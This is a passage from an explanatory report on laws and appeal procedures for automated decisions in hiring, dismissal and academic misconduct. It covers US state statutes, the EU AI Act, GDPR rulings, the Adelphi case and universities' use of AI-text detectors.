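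### The states

State rules differ in what they cover and when they start. This was the position at the start of October 2026:

| State and rule | In force | Decisions covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, amendment to the Human Rights Act | Since January 1, 2026 | Hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal | Don't use AI with discriminatory effects; tell people about its use |
| California, civil-rights regulations | Since October 1, 2025 | Hiring and other employment decisions | Existing discrimination law applies to the software; keep records for four years |
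| California, privacy regulations | Duties on automated decisions from January 1, 2027 | Hiring and other significant decisions | Notice, access to information, and in some cases an opt-out |
| California, SB 947 | From July 1, 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | A person must corroborate the decision; notice |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | From January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Consequential decisions, including employment | Notice, records, human review |
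| Connecticut, SB 5 | Tools deployed from October 1, 2027 | Employment decisions | Disclosure |

Illinois's law goes furthest against bias itself. It bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, and specifically from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. It doesn't require an audit, though without one an employer won't know whether it is complying.

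California's civil-rights regulations give employers a reason to test for bias, because evidence of testing, or the lack of it, can count for or against them if they face a claim. This weakens the incentive to keep tests secret under the privilege ruling in *Mobley*, since a secret test can't help in court.

Colorado, by contrast, narrowed its law before it took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have been the first broad state law on high-risk AI, but the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It still requires transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). It applies to software that "materially influences" a decision. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's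 xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Vendors often write contracts that make customers cover any legal costs, and large customers try to make vendors do the same. Colorado's new law voids clauses that would protect a party from the consequences of its own discriminatory acts with these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A vendor whose model caused discrimination couldn't pass all its legal costs to an employer that only used the model, nor could an employer make the vendor cover the costs of a discriminatory cut-off the employer chose.

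Connecticut's law, signed in late May 2026, is mostly about disclosure. It requires no risk assessments and does not address algorithmic discrimination, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the notice rules, so applicants can't sue over a missing notice, but employers can't use their reliance on AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Ogletree Deakins).

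### What happened to California's "No Robo Bosses" bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first version of the bill in October 2025. It would have covered hiring as well as promotion, discipline and firing. According to HR Dive, the objections included "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The legislature then passed SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, the last day to act on it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes how unions had tied their support for a presidential run to the bills.

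The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) does not cover hiring. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on software, a person must corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other evidence, such as the employee's work or a manager's evaluation. The employer can't use output that this person can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data the software used.

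A check is weak if the reviewer can confirm an output using the same data that produced it. If a tool marks a call-centre worker as rude because it misreads a hoarse voice, the recordings and ratings behind the score may be consistent with it. A reviewer might catch the mistake by listening to the calls, but not by looking only at the ratings. A Kaiser Permanente phone worker with a hoarse voice told Johnson that she had struggled with software that scores her empathy.

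The bill also became much weaker as it was revised. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that workers could at first sue for themselves and demand a copy of 12 months of their data. In the final version, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. If each dismissal counts as one violation, a company that let software fire 100 people would owe $50,000, probably less than the cost of having managers examine every case properly.

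A strong feature of the final text is that once the state shows an employer used such software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. New York's law has no equivalent, and an employer there can privately decide that its tool isn't covered and wait for someone to prove otherwise.

### The European Union

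The EU's AI Act classifies tools as high-risk according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and informing decisions on promotion and dismissal. In education, it includes deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The list clearly covers essay scorers. It is less clear whether it covers an AI-text detector that a university runs on coursework, because a take-home essay may not be a "test". Publishers' use of detectors isn't on the list.

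The duties for these uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, the date many older papers still give. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. Until then, European applicants rely on older discrimination and data-protection law, though the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work or in education has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

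The provider, usually the vendor, has most of the duties. Before selling a high-risk tool, it must assess the tool's risks, examine the training and test data for likely biases, test the tool's accuracy and document how it works. It must also design the tool so that a person can oversee it, understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output) and override it. Providers of hiring and education tools check their own compliance, with no outside auditor. The Act also sets no threshold for the impact ratio, so vendors must decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, with help from technical standards.

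An employer or university that uses the tool has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor how the tool performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell staff, and the people the decisions are about, that it is using the tool. An employer that puts its own name on a tool or changes it substantially takes on the provider's duties. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

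The Act itself does not require either side to pay an applicant damages. A person who lost a job because of a biased tool would still have to use national discrimination law, though the vendor's documentation could help if a court ordered its release.

### Too costly and vague, or too easy to avoid?

Technology companies argued that Colorado's original law would drive firms out of the state. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), critics feared significant costs and burdens for companies with employees or customers there. This objection is strongest for small employers, which may subscribe to one résumé ranker and have no way of testing it. It is much weaker for the vendor, which can test once and spread the cost over all its customers. The EU puts most of the work on providers for much the same reason.

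It is fairer to complain that SB 947 is vague. The bill doesn't define "primarily", so an employer can't easily know whether a decision meets that standard. Suppose a warehouse system gives a worker a reliability score of 40 out of 100, and a manager who has also seen two late arrivals dismisses her. The score may have prompted the manager to look for the late arrivals, or only confirmed a decision already made. A cautious employer would send the notice in every case, which would create roughly the volume of paperwork that Newsom objected to in the 2025 bill.

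Critics answer that vague or narrow wording mostly helps employers. New York's test is whether a score outweighs everything else, Colorado's is whether it materially influences the decision, and SB 947's is whether the employer primarily relied on it. In each case only the employer knows, at least until somebody investigates. The manager in the UK regulator's example glances at the candidates marked red before rejecting them. Under New York's rules, the company could say that the score was one factor among several and publish nothing. Colorado's wording would probably cover this case.

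The EU's approach is harder to avoid in this way, because adding a manager to the process doesn't change what the software is for. The Act exempts tools on the high-risk list that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome, and a vendor might claim this exemption by describing a résumé ranker as preparation for a recruiter. But the exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks candidates by predicted fit almost certainly does that.

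## How can a person challenge an automated decision?

Audits compare groups and lawsuits usually take years, so someone who has been rejected for a job or accused of cheating needs a person to reconsider their case. Students can usually ask for this, though the quality of the response varies widely. Job applicants in Europe often have a legal right to it but seldom learn enough to use it, and US law gives most applicants no general right to an appeal. Where universities and ombudsmen publish figures, between one in seven and one in three disputed cases end in the student's favour.

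### What an appeal needs

An appeal can work only under five conditions:

1. The person knows that the institution used a tool. A student who thinks a lecturer simply disliked the essay will defend the essay and never question the software.
2. The person sees the evidence. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* points out that a plagiarism report lets the reader compare the essay with its supposed source, while an AI score comes with no text to compare. A bare percentage is hard to answer, so the institution has to set out whatever else made it suspicious.
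3. The person has time to prepare an answer, but the hearing comes before memories fade.
4. Somebody who didn't make the first decision decides the appeal.
5. The penalty waits until the appeal ends.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, says in its *Casework note* that a university should tell a student in writing what it suspects them of and why, and give them all the relevant evidence, including detector reports. The university has to prove its case.

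In one complaint from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university called an international student to an oral exam because Turnitin had flagged some coursework. The university shared none of its evidence beforehand. The student said it was hard to remember the work after so much time, but the university gave a mark of zero and rejected the appeal because "the grounds had not been met". The OIA upheld the complaint.

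The fifth condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a final-year nursing student at Australian Catholic University (ACU) who waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. The university had not penalised her, but employers could see from the transcript that something was wrong.

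### The appeal that Orion Newby got

In January 2026 a New York judge annulled a finding by Adelphi, a private university, that Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, had used AI to write a history essay (Marber 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

Newby handed in the essay on November 7, 2024, after working on it with a tutor from Adelphi's support programme. His professor gave it a zero on November 17. Three days later the professor asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and then reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, which had rated the essay human-written. On December 3 the academic integrity officer notified him that he was responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby appealed by email on December 5, and the same officer rejected the appeal on December 7.

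Press and legal accounts differ on what happened. The law firm Steptoe refers to a misconduct hearing, but the ruling records only a meeting with the professor and an exchange of messages. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. Marber found that Adelphi had reached its conclusion irrationally and had broken its own rules, but she did not decide whether Newby had used AI.

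Newby's case met the first three of the five conditions fairly well. He knew about the tool and its score, and almost two weeks passed between his written answer and the finding. The appeal failed the fourth condition because the officer was reviewing his own decision, although the officer wrote that a group of faculty had also looked at the report. It failed the fifth because Newby was given the zero before anybody had asked him about AI.

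Marber also criticized Adelphi for ignoring the two detector results and for not letting Newby bring the adviser its code of conduct promised. But she based her best-known statement, that the finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason", on an email from the professor to Newby. He wrote that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Marber held that this undermined the accusation. Her reasoning is weak, because the professor never withdrew the charge. The procedural faults are much better grounds for the result.

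The ruling also doesn't establish whether detectors are reliable, because Marber didn't discuss Turnitin's accuracy. The evidence Adelphi ignored was two more detector scores, which are weak proof of innocence because some free detectors almost never flag anything. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) suggests that Adelphi could have gathered better evidence by interviewing the tutors and examining the files.

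Other courts need not follow the decision, because the New York Supreme Court is a trial court, despite its name. It also reviews private universities only for arbitrary decisions and breaches of their own rules. Adelphi lost partly because it had promised students an adviser and a meaningful hearing, so a college that promises less would have fewer rules to breach. The legal newsletter LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) still draws a sensible general lesson, that someone who wasn't involved in the first decision should hear the appeal.

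Steptoe contrasts the case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota had expelled. No detector was involved; the professor had judged that the student's answers didn't match his earlier writing and contained ideas the class hadn't covered. The student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal, which the court held was enough. A proper procedure therefore protects the university in court but doesn't guarantee that the finding is right.

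Newby won 14 months after he was accused. Newsday reports that his family spent six figures on legal costs to contest a penalty of a workshop, because a second finding could have led to expulsion. Few students could afford to challenge a decision this way.

### What universities now do with a detector's score

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. According to its vice provost's memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a third of the hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector's output. Students couldn't see that output before their instructor did, so they couldn't raise a problem first.

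Some faculty objected in a complaint posted as WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They argued that the university already banned accusations based on a score alone, and that a flag was a useful reason to look closer, for instance by comparing the essay with a student's earlier work. They also asked what would replace the detector. Their objection is reasonable, since people's hunches are unreliable too, and Davis cites research in which even experts wrongly suspected 4% or more of human texts. But the hearing-board figure suggests that the ban wasn't working. Instructors kept bringing cases based only on a score, and students had to go through a hearing to get them dismissed.

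Other universities have also decided against relying on AI detectors. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites cost, bias against students whose first language isn't English, and the university's own tests, in which the tool sometimes rated human text as 100% AI. A Boise State committee, in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), rejected detector output as evidence of misconduct. Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026) found that some South African universities had dropped detectors and that many others refuse to treat a score as conclusive. According to Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (2026), Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts.

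These decisions don't amount to a general move away from AI detectors. Undark (2025) reported that almost three-quarters of California's community colleges and nearly all of the California State University system used Turnitin, though a college can buy Turnitin's plagiarism checker without relying on its AI scores. Some teachers keep a detector but change how they respond to a flag. In *A brief update*, the writing teacher Anna Mills tells students that before she gives a grade, she will look at what they have shared about their writing process and may ask to meet them, which is close to what Newby lacked.

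### Drafts and oral explanations

If a score isn't proof, an accused student can show how they wrote the essay, either by sharing drafts and notes or by explaining it aloud. Both are better evidence than a percentage, but providing them takes work for the student.

Drafts can help a student contest a misconduct allegation only if the student kept them and the university considers them. One autistic student gave a disciplinary panel details of how they had planned and prepared an essay. The OIA found that the panel hadn't properly considered this material, and that it had compared the essay with other work without showing the student all of that work. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. In another OIA case, a postgraduate supplied earlier versions of an essay that contained apparently invented references, but the university still upheld the allegation.

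Requests for evidence can also go too far. ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, according to emails that Bergin describes. A student who feared having to repeat a unit complied, but told Bergin, "They're not police". The university said it no longer makes these requests.

Some people want universities to collect drafts from all students, so that nobody has to produce them under suspicion. Goldbach (2026), who sells software that documents the writing process, argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a record of an argument collapsing and being rebuilt is the one thing a paraphrasing tool can't fake. That claim is too strong, because a student can ask a chatbot for four drafts that get steadily better. Timestamps and a conversation with the student would make faking harder, but they would also mean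 closer monitoring for everyone.

Oral exams test understanding directly, but Goldbach is right that they favour people who think fast and speak easily over those who think slowly and write well. They also allow new kinds of mistakes. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a second-language speaker of English who told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google, which the panel recorded as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA advises allowing for how long ago the student did the work, and asking how they prepared it as well as what they know.

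Supervised exams avoid the dispute. England's regulator, the Office for Students, wants universities to make assessments "secure", which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Students lose extended writing as a result. Reagle, a professor who thinks detection works, describes in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* a plan to replace polished reading responses with short notes and in-class quizzes because students resent the policing.

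### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people, including job applicants, workers and sometimes students, from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

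An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and get a human to intervene.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an employer can say that a manager made the decision even if the manager only glanced at a red label and clicked "reject". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-rating agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

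The court reasoned that SCHUFA could explain how it had calculated the score, but the lender couldn't. If SCHUFA's scoring hadn't counted as a decision, the borrower would have had nobody to ask for an explanation.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sends employers a "do not recommend" label. If managers almost always follow the label, the vendor may be making the decision and may have to explain and reconsider it. But the court set no percentage for "strongly", so an applicant would need evidence of how often managers overrule the software, which only the employer and perhaps the vendor have.

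A second judgment, in February 2025, dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the person is entitled to an understandable account of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula doesn't qualify. One acceptable form is to explain how different data would have changed the result. A rejected job applicant might be told, for example, "without the eighteen-month gap, you would have passed", which would be useful in an appeal.

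### Dismissal by algorithm

The clearest test of what counts as human involvement was a court case in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers from the UK and Portugal after its software detected supposed fraud. In 2021 a district court accepted that Uber's staff had made the decisions. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, calling the staff's involvement "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the staff had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts.

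About two and a half years after the drivers sued, the appeal court ordered Uber to give them information about the automated decisions. The order did not give them their work back. In October 2023, another Amsterdam ruling made Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers the same situation with fewer loopholes. It applies to people who get work through platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law.

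- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract.
- The platform must give written reasons for such a decision no later than the day it takes effect.
- The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

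The duties to explain and review cover decisions that software "supported" as well as those it made, so a platform can't avoid them by having a manager click to approve each decision. This is the most important difference from Article 22. However, the directive doesn't suspend the penalty during the review, so a driver could go two weeks without income. It also doesn't cover warehouse and call-centre workers whose employers use similar software but aren't platforms.

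### People who never learn that software rejected them

A dismissed driver knows there is a decision to challenge, but a job applicant usually can't tell from a rejection email whether a recruiter reviewed the application. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the Workday case, had to infer from the number and timing of his rejections that they were automated.

The GDPR requires organizations to tell people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. An employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions, as many in the UK regulator's sample did, won't send that notice. As a result, the applicants whose files nobody really read are the least likely to hear that they can appeal. In education, too, people can be unfairly suspected without being told, as happened when admissions officers marked down essays that sounded machine-written.

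Notice alone wouldn't solve the problem, because applicants still couldn't compare their results with anyone else's. The employer may also fill the job before it finishes reviewing the case. It could keep a few interview places open until the time for appeals runs out, which is the nearest equivalent in hiring to suspending a penalty.

### Who appeals, and how often they succeed

The evidence comes from universities because no comparable figures exist for rejected job applicants. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists outcomes for a small number of formal cases, and the OIA's *Annual Report 2025* covers all kinds of student complaints.

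| Cases | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London, AI cases, 2024/25 | Not proven | 2 of 14 |
| OIA, all complaints closed in 2025 | Upheld at least in part, or settled | 20% |
| ACU, all misconduct referrals, 2024 | Dismissed after investigation | about 25% |
| Washington State University, hearing-board AI cases, 2023–2025 | Not responsible, because a detector was the only evidence | 33% |

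The rows measure different things. ACU's figure includes students who may not have contested anything, and the university disputes the internal documents that put its total near 6,000 cases. The Washington State figure is the closest to a success rate for appeals, because students there can take an instructor's decision to the hearing board, according to the university's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*. The figure is a minimum, since other students may have won for other reasons.

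The OIA's 20% success rate understates the chances of a student with an eligible complaint. Another 20% of complaints were ineligible, mostly because the student hadn't finished the university's own procedure, and students withdrew 9%. About 28% of the remaining complaints succeeded. Complaints about academic discipline were less successful, with 61% not upheld.

Few accused students complain to the OIA. Academic discipline made up 5% of its 4,234 complaints in 2025, or about 210 for all of England and Wales, and the OIA describes the number about AI as low. It suspects that students are less likely to complain if the penalty is light or the university treats the matter as a lesson. Those who do complain do so about three months after the university's final decision, then wait 81 days on average.

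Law students are over-represented among complainants, which the OIA thinks may reflect confidence with formal processes. International students are over-represented too, and 42% of complainants said they had a disability. This could mean that universities treat these students worse or that they are more willing to complain, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A high success rate for appeals is also a poor guide to how many mistakes remain. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20% of the wrongly rejected appeal, compared with 5% of the others. If all 65 appeals are decided correctly, 20 of them, or 31%, will succeed, although only 10% of the rejections were wrong. The other 80 wrongly rejected people never get a correction.

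Appeals can make outcomes less equal between groups. If a tool wrongly rejects 50 people from each of two groups, 30% of them appeal in one group but only 10% in the other, and every appeal succeeds, then 35 mistakes remain in the first group and 45 in the second.

### Do appeals cost too much?

Accused students at ACU waited months for their cases to be heard, which the university's complaints team blamed on high volumes and too few staff. Employers face larger numbers. If all 9,900 rejected applicants appealed at the firm with 10,000 applications for 100 posts, and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. That is nearly as long as it would take to read every application, so the tool would save little time if everyone appealed.

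But few people appeal. If 5% did, the reviews would take 165 hours, or about a month of one person's time, and the firm would still avoid 95% of the reading. Chatbots may raise the rate by making appeals as easy to write as applications. The employer could then require each appeal to identify a specific error, such as a wrong date or a garbled transcript, though this rule would again favour confident applicants who know what to look for.

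Much of the cost of hearings also comes from using the detector. Washington State ran 148,547 pieces of work through it in a single term, and Davis estimated that even a 1% error rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. A university that accuses so many people has little reason to object to the cost of hearing them. If it can afford only 100 proper hearings, it should bring at most 100 cases, choosing those with evidence beyond a score.

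A successful appeal can also help people other than the one who made it. If a reviewer finds that the software treats every career break as a lack of experience, the employer can fix the rule and rescore everybody it affected, including people who never complained. This works only if reviewers record why an appeal succeeded and somebody rechecks the other files. The ruling in Newby's case cleared one student's record, but the judge ordered nothing for anybody else Adelphi had judged in the same way.
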